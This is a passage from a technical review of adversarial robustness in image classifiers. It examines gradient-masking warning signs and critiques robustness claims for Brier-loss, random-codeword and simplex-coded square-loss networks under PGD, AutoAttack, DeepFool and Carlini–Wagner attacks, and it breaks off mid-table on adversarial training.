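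Even small measurement errors could matter. Mahmood and colleagues calculate that in an example contest with a 2% winning margin and 12% of ballots left blank, an attack succeeding on 10% of bubbles would shift the result by 2.5 points. The printed attacks were weaker than the digital ones because printing and scanning destroyed much of the added pattern.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences published at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that 7 of 9 relied on gradient masking. Its list of symptoms became the standard checklist. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) restate or extend it:

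- Attacks that use no gradients from the model beat attacks that do. These include query-based attacks, which only observe the model's outputs, and transfer attacks, which reuse adversarial examples made for another model.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker can change the image without limit. Even at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier should beat random guessing.
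- Accuracy fails to fall, or rises, as the limit grows.
- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps, or a stronger attack lowers accuracy far below the result of a one-step attack.

The cross-entropy results on ResNet-20 show the second symptom on both training sets. On Gray-C, accuracy rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the limit grows. Lee and Chandrakasan saw the first symptom in their CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, where an attack that used no gradients from the model was stronger than one that used them.

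The symptoms do not always appear together. Gomes tested a defence called Adversarial Interpolation, which kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 but only 39% under AutoAttack. It also kept 4% under unlimited PGD, a small but clear symptom, since a sound model should fall to zero. A query-based attack left 73.0%, only slightly less than PGD, so a tester relying on that comparison would probably have seen nothing wrong. Another defence, Feature Scatter, did fall to zero under unlimited PGD, although its accuracy dropped from 67.5% under PGD to 39% under AutoAttack.

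Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that many researchers treat a clean result on the checklist's five characteristics as proof that a defence is sound. Popovic and colleagues studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the characteristics do not cover every case of gradient masking. Finding one of them is therefore good evidence of masking, but finding none proves little. *Fluently Lying* (2026) cites the failure of transfer attacks as evidence against masking in an object detector, but leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

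*DRIFT* (2025) checks the gradient more directly. It moves each image a short distance forward and backward along 10 random directions and compares the measured change in loss with the change the gradient predicts. It also measures the gradient's length, which would reveal the zero gradients of the ballot networks.

The slope test is less reliable at detecting another form of masking that Gomes found, in which the loss rises steeply right next to the image and then quickly falls again. The gradient there is accurate, but following it doesn't help the attacker. *DRIFT* uses steps of 0.01 or less in $\ell_2$ distance, whereas a full FGSM step at 8/255 moves a CIFAR image about 1.7. A model could therefore pass the slope test even if its gradient misleads an attacker who takes the larger step.

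## Softmax networks trained with the Brier loss, tested in 2018

*Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018) reported that changing the training loss alone can make an image classifier much harder to attack. Saito and Roy trained DenseNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small clothing images in the same format as MNIST's digits. Some of the reported accuracies under attack are very high for networks that never trained on attacked images, and the paper's own tables give good reasons to doubt these figures.

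### Three networks with the same clean accuracy

For each dataset, Saito and Roy trained three versions of the network:

- The cross-entropy network has a softmax output and one-hot labels.
- The Brier network has the same output and labels but minimizes squared error on the probabilities. (They average over the classes instead of summing, which only changes the loss by a constant factor.)
- The codeword network has 128 outputs, each squeezed between −1 and 1 by a tanh function. Each class has a random list of 128 numbers as its target, and the network predicts the class whose target is nearest to its output.

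On clean images, the three networks' accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points on any dataset. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when the attacker has full access to the network and counts any wrong class as a success. Attack sizes are on a 0 to 1 brightness scale, so 0.08 is about 20/255, well above the usual limit of 8/255. The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start, and the momentum attack adds a running average of past gradients.

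| Attack | Setting | Cross-entropy | Brier | Codewords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 19.3 | 66.6 | 60.4 |
| PGD | 0.08 | 4.1 | 66.8 | 87.7 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.1 | 60.8 | 83.9 |
| Basic iterative | 0.05 | 5.3 | 42.4 | 63.4 |
| Basic iterative | 0.1 | 4.2 | 24.0 | 39.0 |
| Basic iterative | 0.2 | 4.2 | 17.4 | 21.3 |
| Momentum | 0.2 | 4.1 | 46.7 | 53.6 |
| DeepFool | 40 iterations | 3.1 | 6.1 | 58.2 |
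| Carlini–Wagner | c = 10 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 58.5 |

The Brier network keeps two thirds of its accuracy under PGD at 0.08 and almost none under DeepFool or the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack

DeepFool does not use a training loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed it to find the smallest $\ell_2$ change that carries an image across a decision boundary. For a linear two-class classifier that predicts the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, that change is exactly $-f(x)\,w/\lVert w \rVert^2$. A deep network isn't linear, so DeepFool replaces each class score with its tangent at the current image. It then estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class $k$:

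$$d_k = \frac{|z_k - z_c|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_c \rVert}$$

DeepFool steps to the nearest of these boundaries, recomputes the tangents and repeats until the label changes. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, the first class is correct, and the two gradient differences have lengths 4 and 10. The distances are 2/4 = 0.5 and 4/10 = 0.4, so the attack steps toward the third class even though its logit is the lowest. Doubling every logit doubles both the logit gaps and the gradient differences, so the step stays the same.

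The Carlini–Wagner $\ell_2$ attack works on the logits. To make the network choose class $t$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 + c \cdot \max\Bigl(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\Bigr)$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls to zero once $t$ has the highest logit. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term and found that cross-entropy was the worst. The target logit rises almost linearly on the path to an adversarial example, but the softmax probability stays flat for most of the path and then jumps. With cross-entropy, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough for the search to make progress at the start was therefore far too large by the end.

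A logit difference also avoids a problem that better optimization cannot fix, which is that the point with the highest loss may be classified correctly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example for cross-entropy, and a ten-class version shows the same problem with the Brier loss. Suppose the first class is correct and the attacker can reach either the probabilities (0.11, 0.09, 0.1, …, 0.1) or (0.49, 0.51, 0, …, 0). Only the second is a misclassification, but the first has the higher cross-entropy (2.21 against 0.71) and Brier loss (0.88 against 0.52).

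DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack nearly wiped out the Brier network's accuracy, but this doesn't prove that the network was as fragile as the cross-entropy one. Neither attack has a fixed limit on the size of the change, and every defence fails when the change is large enough (*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, 2019). Comparing the two networks therefore requires the size of the successful changes, which Saito and Roy don't report for either attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did report it for DeepFool. On one CIFAR-10 network, its average change was 2.3% of the length of the image (its $\ell_2$ norm), against 12% for FGSM.

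A small $c$ penalizes large changes to the input more heavily. On MNIST at $c = 0.01$, the Brier network kept 89.7% accuracy and the cross-entropy network kept 0.8%. At $c = 10$, the Brier network's accuracy fell to 11.8%. The gap at $c = 0.01$ may mean that the attack needed larger changes to fool the Brier network. But Brier training also tends to produce smaller logits, which could explain some or all of the gap. Because $c$ multiplies the logits, dividing them all by ten has the same effect on the attack as dividing $c$ by ten.

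### Which loss the other attacks climbed

FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method and the momentum attack all change an input to increase a loss. Saito and Roy ran them with CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks, which uses cross-entropy by default. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, explain that a shared library helps researchers tell whether a model is robust or the attack was poorly implemented. Saito and Roy changed the library to use squared error when attacking networks trained on it, reasoning that an attacker with full access would know the network's loss.

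The codeword network needed a different attack loss because it doesn't output class probabilities. But the Brier network has an ordinary softmax, so PGD could have maximized cross-entropy or a logit difference. Instead, the comparison changed the attack loss along with the training loss, and the attack on the Brier network followed a gradient that almost vanishes on confidently classified images.

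The attacks in the table missed many adversarial examples. At a limit of 0.05, the basic iterative method cut the Brier network's accuracy to 42.4%. Each of those altered images is also within a limit of 0.08, so the network's true accuracy at 0.08 cannot be above 42.4%. PGD left it at 66.8% at that limit, which is too high by at least 24 points. The two attacks are similar, but Saito and Roy ran the basic iterative method for 10 steps of 0.05 and PGD for 40 steps of 0.01. The larger steps may have carried the image out of the flat region around its starting point. At a limit of 0.1, accuracy under the two attacks differed by 37 points for the Brier network and 0.1 points for the cross-entropy network. The Brier network's accuracy at 0.1 was also higher under PGD than under the basic iterative method on the other datasets, MNIST (89.6% against 49.0%) and Fashion-MNIST (31.5% against 17.6%).

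The 46.7% accuracy under the momentum attack at 0.2 has the same problem. The basic iterative method left only 17.4% at the same limit, so the higher figure reflects the momentum attack's failure. A limit of 0.2 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 51 of 255 brightness steps, which should leave an undefended network with little accuracy. Even with the defence tested in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), accuracy fell smoothly to 0% as the limit grew.

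Even the lower figures are probably too high. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested several fast forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the best kept 42.43% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation of 8/255. If the basic iterative result were accurate, the Brier network would have matched that accuracy without adversarial training, at a larger perturbation of 0.05 (nearly 13/255).

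The gap is similar for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. At a limit of 0.4 on CIFAR-10, the momentum attack made the cross-entropy network predict the target class on every image, and the Brier network on 46.8% of images. Such an attack starts where the target's probability is close to zero, and the Brier gradient is tiny there too. At its strongest setting, L-BFGS, an older attack with no fixed limit on how much it changes the image, succeeded on 99.4% of images with the Brier network.

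Gradient masking explains these patterns well, but Saito and Roy don't report the networks' margins or gradient sizes, so it is unclear whether the gradients rounded to zero or just pointed in poor directions. Rerunning PGD on the logits would have tested for masking directly. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) did this for a different defence because a saturated softmax might mask gradients, and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling.

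### Transfer attacks

Saito and Roy also generated adversarial images by attacking the cross-entropy network, then tested the other two networks on them. This avoids the problem of masked gradients, because the attack never uses the gradients of the network being tested.

| Dataset | Network | Carlini–Wagner, c = 0.01 | DeepFool, 10 iterations | Momentum, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Brier | 48.3 | 45.1 | 89.5 |
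| CIFAR-10 | Codewords | 61.2 | 61.7 | 92.6 |
| MNIST | Brier | 99.6 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| MNIST | Codewords | 99.6 | 97.3 | 99.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Brier | 93.7 | 93.3 | 83.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Codewords | 95.2 | 94.6 | 93.5 |

These high accuracies don't show how much of the resistance came from the Brier loss, because Saito and Roy did not test the images on a second cross-entropy network trained from a different random start. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for changes that only just fool the network under attack, and such images often fail to fool other networks. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing transfer with high-confidence adversarial examples, which lie well past the decision boundary. Their high-confidence examples transferred from an ordinary network to a defensively distilled one.

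Saito and Roy note that the transfer attacks were weaker than the attacks with full access, as one would expect of a sound model. But on Fashion-MNIST, the momentum attack with a limit of 0.01 left the Brier network with 83.9% accuracy by transfer and 83.6% with full access, so access to the network's own gradients barely helped the attacker. They did not run the transfer test at the larger limits, where the full-access results look least believable.

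### Smaller Lipschitz bounds

Saito and Roy's own explanation is that squared error produces layers that amplify small changes less. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For a network with constant $\Lambda$ and a loss $J$ with constant $\lambda$, they cite the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[J_{\text{adv}}] \le \mathbb{E}[J] + \lambda \Lambda \varepsilon$$

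where $J_{\text{adv}}$ is the worst loss within distance $\varepsilon$ of the input. They computed an upper bound for each convolutional layer from its largest singular value, which is the most the layer can stretch its input. The Brier network's bounds were smaller than the cross-entropy network's on all three datasets, by up to a factor of three.

A smaller $\Lambda$ is weak evidence of robustness, because dividing every logit by three also divides $\Lambda$ by three without changing any decision. Robustness depends on the margin relative to $\Lambda$. If a margin of 12 can fall by at most 6 per unit of change in the image, the prediction stays the same for any change smaller than 2. A margin of 4 that can fall by at most 2 per unit gives the same protection. Brier training limits the growth of the margins, so one would expect a smaller $\Lambda$ even if the decision boundaries had not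 moved.

The inequality is also limited because it bounds the loss, not the error rate, and the two networks have different losses. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) shows that softmax cross-entropy and the distance between output and target both have finite Lipschitz constants, but comparing $\Lambda$ alone leaves out $\lambda$. Standard DenseNets also use batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers and can cancel a change in the size of a layer's weights. Saito and Roy leave the reasons for the improvement to future work.

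### Random codewords as targets

The paper's abstract reports accuracy gains of up to 98.7 points and cuts in targeted attack success of up to 99.8 points. Both figures come from the codeword network on MNIST, under a Carlini–Wagner attack that doesn't suit it. The attack assumes that the highest output marks the predicted class, but the codeword network has 128 outputs for ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy stayed between 58.3% and 58.6% as $c$ rose a thousandfold, which suggests that the attack was changing the images in ways that had little effect on the predicted class.

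PGD on squared error isn't well suited to this network either. Maximizing squared error can push an image deeper into its own class, as *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) also notes. With codewords, the attack can also raise the loss without changing the prediction. Two random codewords of length 128 are typically about 9.2 apart. If the output moves 5 units away from its own codeword at right angles to the directions of the nine others, the squared error rises from 0 to 25 and the prediction stays the same. The results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this explanation. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the codeword network kept 60.4% accuracy after one step of FGSM and 83.9% after 40 steps of PGD. A one-step attack that beats a many-step attack is a standard sign of gradient masking.

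Saito and Roy therefore built a tailored version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that replaces logit differences with differences in distance to the codewords. At $c = 1$, its success rate in reaching a chosen class rose from 36.2% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10, from 0.6% to 77.2% on MNIST and from 59.2% to 82.9% on Fashion-MNIST. Attacks on the cross-entropy network succeeded every time, and Saito and Roy interpreted the remaining gap as extra robustness.

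But this attack has no fixed limit on the change, so a perfect version would always succeed, and the remaining failures may be due more to the search than to the network. Saito and Roy again do not report how large the successful changes were. Their formula also measures the distance from the logits to the codewords, whereas the network compares codewords with its tanh outputs. A codeword entry of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 1.47, so if the code follows the formula, the attack aims at slightly the wrong point. Saito and Roy did not tailor PGD in the same way. The codeword network also differs from the Brier network in its output function, targets and number of outputs, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of squared error itself.

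Later researchers did re-test a more elaborate defence built on codewords. As *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes it, this defence combines several networks and spaces its codewords far apart. It did well in its designers' tests with PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues significantly reduced its robustness using PGD with a custom loss. Their paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), got around all thirteen published defences it examined. They call the choice of loss the key component of a tailored attack, and add that the techniques underlying the defences may still have some merit. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) found that codeword ensembles hold up better when their member networks are independent and their codewords are well separated. *Contrastive ECOC*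 (2025) continues this work.

Nobody appears to have published a similar re-test of Saito and Roy's Brier networks, either with AutoAttack or with PGD on logit differences.

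## Square loss with simplex-coded labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Simplex coding replaces the random class targets used by Saito and Roy with $K$ points on a sphere, one per class, placed as far from one another as possible. In *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers* (preprint 2021, NeurIPS 2022), Hu, Wang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers to match these targets, using square loss on the raw outputs. They also proved that very wide networks trained with square loss keep their decision boundary away from the data and recover the true class probabilities. In the experiments, square loss gave better robustness and calibration than cross-entropy, but most of the robustness gain disappears under AutoAttack, and the calibration gain depends on how the outputs are converted to probabilities.

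### Targets at the corners of a simplex

With two classes, the codes are −1 and 1. With three, they are the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, and with four, the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With $K$ classes, any two of the unit-length codes have dot product $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle between them is 96.4° for ten classes and 90.6° for 100. Equivalently, one can subtract $1/K$ from every entry of each one-hot label and scale the result to unit length. For three classes this gives (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) and its two rearrangements.

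Simplex codes are one-hot codes with their centre moved to the origin. A network with a trainable bias in its last layer could fit either set equally well, but one may be easier to reach in training. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network (WRN-16-10) reached 95.02% clean accuracy with simplex codes and 89.75% with one-hot codes. The one-hot network still had not fitted its training set after 200 epochs. On CIFAR-100, the two codings did about equally well once the one-hot version had two extra constants that enlarge the true class's target and its weight in the loss.

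Training minimizes $\lVert f(x) - v_y \rVert^2$, where $f(x)$ is the list of raw outputs and $v_y$ the code of the true class. If the true class probabilities for an input are $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$, the output with the lowest expected loss is the average of the codes, weighted by those probabilities:

$$f^* = \sum_j \eta_j v_j$$

Its dot product with $v_k$ is $\eta_k - (1-\eta_k)/(K-1)$. Solving for $\eta_k$ gives the formula that Hu and colleagues use to convert outputs to probabilities:

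$$\eta_k = \frac{(K-1)\,f^*\!\cdot v_k + 1}{K}$$

The estimated probabilities always sum to one, because the codes sum to zero, but individual estimates can fall below 0 or above 1. In a ten-class problem, an output equal to $v_1$ gives the first class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. If the output overshoots to $2v_1$, the first class gets 1.9 and every other class gets −0.1.

### A fixed distance between the boundary and the data

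The theorems cover two-class problems and a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Gradient descent trains only the hidden layer's weights, on square loss plus an $\ell_2$ penalty (a constant $\mu$ times the sum of the squared weights). The hidden layer must be very wide compared with the number of training examples $n$. Each unit's weights then move so little during training that the network behaves almost like a kernel method, a model that is linear in a fixed set of features. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel or "lazy" regime, and it makes the proofs manageable.

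The robustness theorem assumes separable classes, meaning that each input has only one possible label and a gap of fixed width separates the two class regions, which can otherwise have any shape. The training data must also cover both regions, with no part sampled too sparsely. Under these assumptions, with probability approaching one as $n$ and the network's width grow, the network classifies every input from either class correctly, and none of these inputs lies within an $\ell_2$ distance $C$ of the decision boundary. The constant $C > 0$ does not depend on $n$.

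The proof uses a limit on how fast the output can change. Once $n$ is large enough, every point in a class region is close to a training example, where the output is near its target of 1 or −1. The limit therefore keeps the output's absolute value at least 1/4 throughout the region. Since the output is 0 on the decision boundary, the same limit implies a minimum distance between the region and the boundary.

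Hu and colleagues prove the limit on the rate of change for the kernel method that the wide network approximates. For the network itself, they assume that its complexity stays bounded as $n$ grows, which they call a mild assumption. This assumption matters because the rest of the argument depends little on square loss. Any network with outputs near ±1 and a bounded rate of change must have a margin, whatever loss it was trained with. Square loss helps by giving the outputs fixed targets. Under cross-entropy, the outputs on separable data keep growing, and the rate of change grows with them, so this proof doesn't apply. The boundary need not be any closer to the data, however, because the distance depends on the ratio of the output to its rate of change. Hu and colleagues write that they know of no similar guarantee for other losses, though one may exist.

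The theorem also doesn't give the size of $C$. The paper extends the guarantee to $\ell_\infty$ attacks using an inequality with an inverted factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. A change of $\ell_2$ length $C$ can be as small as $C/\sqrt{d}$ per input value. For CIFAR images $d$ is 3,072, so the guaranteed protection per value is about 55 times smaller than $C$, not 55 times larger as the printed inequality implies. Some $\ell_\infty$ protection remains, but it could be far below 2/255.

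*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) gives a reason to expect that. It proves that in the lazy regime a single gradient step is enough to flip the prediction of a network that is wide but not excessively wide, and that the step can shrink in proportion to $1/d$. The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues hold $d$ fixed and let $C$ depend on it.

The paper's illustration uses two interleaved spirals in the plane with 100 training points each. All the networks fitted the training points perfectly. In almost every example, the network trained with square loss and an $\ell_2$ penalty had the lowest test error and the widest visible margin. Cross-entropy with the penalty did better than cross-entropy without it, so part of the benefit came from regularization.

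### Recovering the true probabilities

The calibration theorem covers the other case, in which some inputs could belong to either class. It assumes that the wide network can represent the true probability $\eta(x)$ and that the $\ell_2$ penalty grows with $n$ at a set rate. The recovered probability, $(f(x)+1)/2$ for two classes, then approaches $\eta(x)$ uniformly, so even the largest error over all inputs shrinks to zero. A small error rate would not require this, because the recovered probability only has to be on the same side of one half as $\eta(x)$.

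The guaranteed rate is $n^{-1/(4d-2)}$ for $n$ training examples and $d$ input values. With two input values this is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image and 50,000 training examples, the rate is about 0.999. The theorem therefore gives no useful numerical guarantee for image classifiers, and their calibration has to be measured.

Hu and colleagues argue, building on work by Tong Zhang from 2004, that cross-entropy cannot match this property. The best output under cross-entropy is the log-odds, $\ln(\eta/(1-\eta))$, which goes to infinity as $\eta$ approaches 1. A real network's outputs are bounded. If they never exceed $B$, its predicted probability cannot exceed $e^B/(1+e^B)$, so some calibration error always remains. Under square loss, the best output stays between −1 and 1.

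The argument is correct, but the error is tiny. The ceiling is 0.9933 at $B = 5$ and 0.99995 at $B = 10$, so it only matters for inputs whose labels are almost certain. If $\eta$ stays between 0.01 and 0.99, the log-odds never exceed 4.6 in size, and a flexible enough network can also learn the right probabilities under cross-entropy, because cross-entropy is strictly proper. A ceiling would also make a network underconfident, whereas the cross-entropy networks in the paper's CIFAR tests were visibly overconfident. Their miscalibration must have another cause, most likely the late-training growth in confidence that Guo and colleagues observed.

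Square loss had a clearer advantage in a synthetic test. Hu and colleagues drew 8,000 training points from a square, assigned labels at random according to a known probability, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 500 units. Over 40 repetitions, the worst-case error in the estimated probabilities was lower on average with square loss, and varied less. In one run it was 0.188 for square loss and 0.287 for cross-entropy, so both networks were far off at some points, though their classification error rates were almost identical (16.7% and 16.4%). The probability function as printed, $\sin(\sqrt{2}\pi\lVert x \rVert)$, is negative over about 60% of the square, so the experiment presumably used a variant of it.

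### PGD against AutoAttack

For the image tests, Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and WRN-16-10 on both, five times each. Apart from the loss, only the learning rate and batch size could differ, and each network used the better of two combinations. Square loss was sensitive to this choice, and the square-loss ResNets never got beyond random guessing at the higher learning rate.

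The table gives average accuracy in percent on clean images, after 100 steps of PGD, and after AutoAttack.

| Network | Loss | Clean | PGD 2/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 | AutoAttack 2/255 | AutoAttack 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.15 | 8.81 | 0.65 | 0 | 2.74 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square | 95.04 | 30.53 | 6.64 | 0.86 | 4.10 | <0.1 |
| WRN-16-10, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 93.94 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
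| WRN-16-10, CIFAR-10 | Square | 95.02 | 37.47 | 23.16 | 7.88 | 5.37 | <0.1 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 79.82 | 2.31 | <0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | <0.1 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Square | 78.91 | 13.76 | 4.63 | 1.21 | 3.67 | 0.16 |
| WRN-16-10, CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.89 | 0.83 | <0.1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| WRN-16-10, CIFAR-100 | Square | 79.65 | 6.48 | 0.42 | <0.1 | 2.73 | <0.1 |

At 8/255, AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to zero. At 2/255, the advantage of square loss on ResNet-18 was 21.7 points under PGD and 1.4 points under AutoAttack. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, it was 36.4 points under PGD and 5.0 points under AutoAttack.

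The square-loss ResNet-18 kept 30.53% accuracy under PGD and 4.10% under AutoAttack, so at least 26 of every 100 test images had an adversarial example within 2/255 that PGD missed. Most of the apparent robustness was therefore a failure of PGD, as in other cases of gradient masking. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, square loss still did better on all four networks, by 1.4 to 5.0 points, which is more than the spread between runs. Hu and colleagues describe this as "significantly higher adversarial accuracy", which is fair in the statistical sense. But getting 95% of images wrong after an invisible change instead of 97% hardly makes a classifier more useful, and they also say that these classifiers are far from robust.

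Standard training seems to leave networks vulnerable to AutoAttack whatever else changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, found that AutoAttack cut the accuracy of nearly every network without adversarial training to below 10%. Its main tests use FGSM and PGD because accuracy under AutoAttack was too low for a useful comparison. Two training set-ups improved robustness in those tests but not under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant. Weaker attacks show larger differences between models, but the tests on square loss show that some of the difference can come from how poorly the attack suits each model.

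### Why maximizing square loss makes a poor attack

Even with simplex codes, maximizing square loss can push an image deeper into its own class. In a ten-class problem, if the image's output starts at its code $v_y$, the loss is 0.56 at the nearest point where the label could change, but 1 at $2v_y$, where the prediction is more secure.

Hu and colleagues' alternative, the angle attack, changes the image to turn the output away from $v_y$ and ignores the output's length. Doubling an output that points along $v_y$ leaves the angle at zero, so it doesn't help the attack. (The paper describes the attack as maximizing the cosine similarity with $v_y$, but an attack has to reduce it.) The angle attack significantly outperformed direct maximization of the square loss.

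It still has a weakness, because a larger angle doesn't always bring the output closer to an error. With ten classes, the label changes after 48° if the output turns straight toward a rival code, but only after about 84° if it turns straight away from one. An attack that only increases the angle can use up its perturbation budget in such a direction.

The PGD figures in the table come from another attack, which was stronger in most of the tests. It computes the class probabilities with the recovery formula, applies a softmax to them as if they were logits, and maximizes cross-entropy. Its gradient puts too little weight on the nearest rival class, because the recovered probabilities are too small to serve as logits. If they are 0.6 for the true class, 0.4 for the nearest rival and 0 for the other eight classes, the nearest rival gets only 16% of the softmax weight on wrong classes. Multiplying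 the recovered probabilities by 20 before the softmax would raise this to over 99%, but Hu and colleagues don't report trying it.

AutoAttack avoids the problem by using the DLR loss and Square Attack. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a better PGD attack on square loss may exist, and they rely on AutoAttack for their conclusions. They also suggest that the difficulty of attacking through the square loss may be an advantage for defenders, but this would be true only against an attacker who used the training loss.

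### Random noise

Hu and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the test images. They call this a black-box attack, but the noise does not depend on the model, so it is a corruption test, and masked gradients cannot distort the result. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over five runs, for noise of increasing standard deviation on a 0 to 1 brightness scale.

| Network | Loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
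|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 90.03 | 69.71 | 41.08 | 24.66 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square | 90.07 | 70.16 | 42.13 | 25.38 |
| WRN-16-10, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 84.78 | 56.63 | 33.70 | 22.41 |
| WRN-16-10, CIFAR-10 | Square | 88.49 | 60.91 | 35.78 | 24.04 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 62.72 | 34.42 | 16.69 | 9.11 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Square | 63.06 | 36.64 | 17.78 | 9.47 |
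| WRN-16-10, CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 60.14 | 26.47 | 10.26 | 5.57 |
| WRN-16-10, CIFAR-100 | Square | 62.01 | 30.69 | 15.11 | 8.88 |

Square loss did better in all 16 comparisons. On ResNet-18 the differences are about a point or less, which is hard to interpret without the spread between runs. On the wide networks, square loss led by 1.6 to 4.9 points. Part of that lead reflects better clean accuracy, which was 1.1 points higher with square loss on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points higher on CIFAR-100, but at a noise level of 0.2 the lead was over 4 points on both datasets. Tuning also explains part of the CIFAR-100 lead, since both losses gave the wide network about 78% clean accuracy at the lower learning rate and only square loss improved at the higher one. These results cover one kind of noise, so they don't show how square loss does on the broader ImageNet-C benchmark.

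### Calibration on clean images

With probabilities from the recovery formula, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 0.0097 for square loss and 0.028 for cross-entropy. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it was 0.068 for square loss and 0.094 for cross-entropy. These differences are much larger than the standard deviations over the five runs, which were 0.005 or less.

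However, the cross-entropy networks were overconfident, an error that temperature scaling corrects by fitting one extra number after training. Hu and colleagues did not report ECE after fitting a temperature, so it is unclear whether square loss does anything that temperature scaling would not. They also don't report log loss or Brier loss, or explain how they handled recovered probabilities above 1. All the figures are for unaltered images, although the paper's other main claim is about altered ones.

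Later results show how much the conversion to probabilities matters. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) compared losses on more than 30 language, speech and vision tasks and applied a softmax to every network's outputs. Its square loss used one-hot codes, with the true-class target raised from 1 to 10 on CIFAR. The ECE figures below are in percent, so 1.0 corresponds to 0.01.

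| Task | Network | Cross-entropy | Square loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 17.9 | 12.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 1.6 | 75.0 |

Square loss is worse on four of these five, but its very high ECE on MNIST comes mostly from applying softmax to the outputs. A network that fits its one-hot target perfectly outputs 1 for the true class and 0 for the other nine, which softmax turns into a probability of only 0.23. The network was right 97.7% of the time, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.75, almost exactly the reported ECE. Reading the outputs directly as probabilities, in line with the theory of square loss, would have removed most of this gap. With the target raised to 10, softmax instead gives a well-fitted example a probability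 of 0.9996.

Hui and colleagues' results therefore don't refute the earlier calibration result, and their ResNet-18 was also much less accurate (about 85% on CIFAR-10, against 95%). But square loss doesn't guarantee good calibration, since the same trained network can be very well or very badly calibrated depending on how its outputs are converted to probabilities. Hui and colleagues propose a hybrid loss that adds the average squared output of the wrong classes to cross-entropy. With this loss, ResNet-18 had an ECE of 8.9% on CIFAR-10 and 10.9% on CIFAR-100, lower than with cross-entropy or square loss alone. The hybrid gave the best calibration of the three losses in 26 of 32 tasks.

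### Square loss in adversarial training

The strongest evidence for square loss as a defence comes from networks trained on attacked images. Hu and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and either 3 or 7 attack steps per image, then tested the networks with AutoAttack at the same limit.

| Attack steps in training | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
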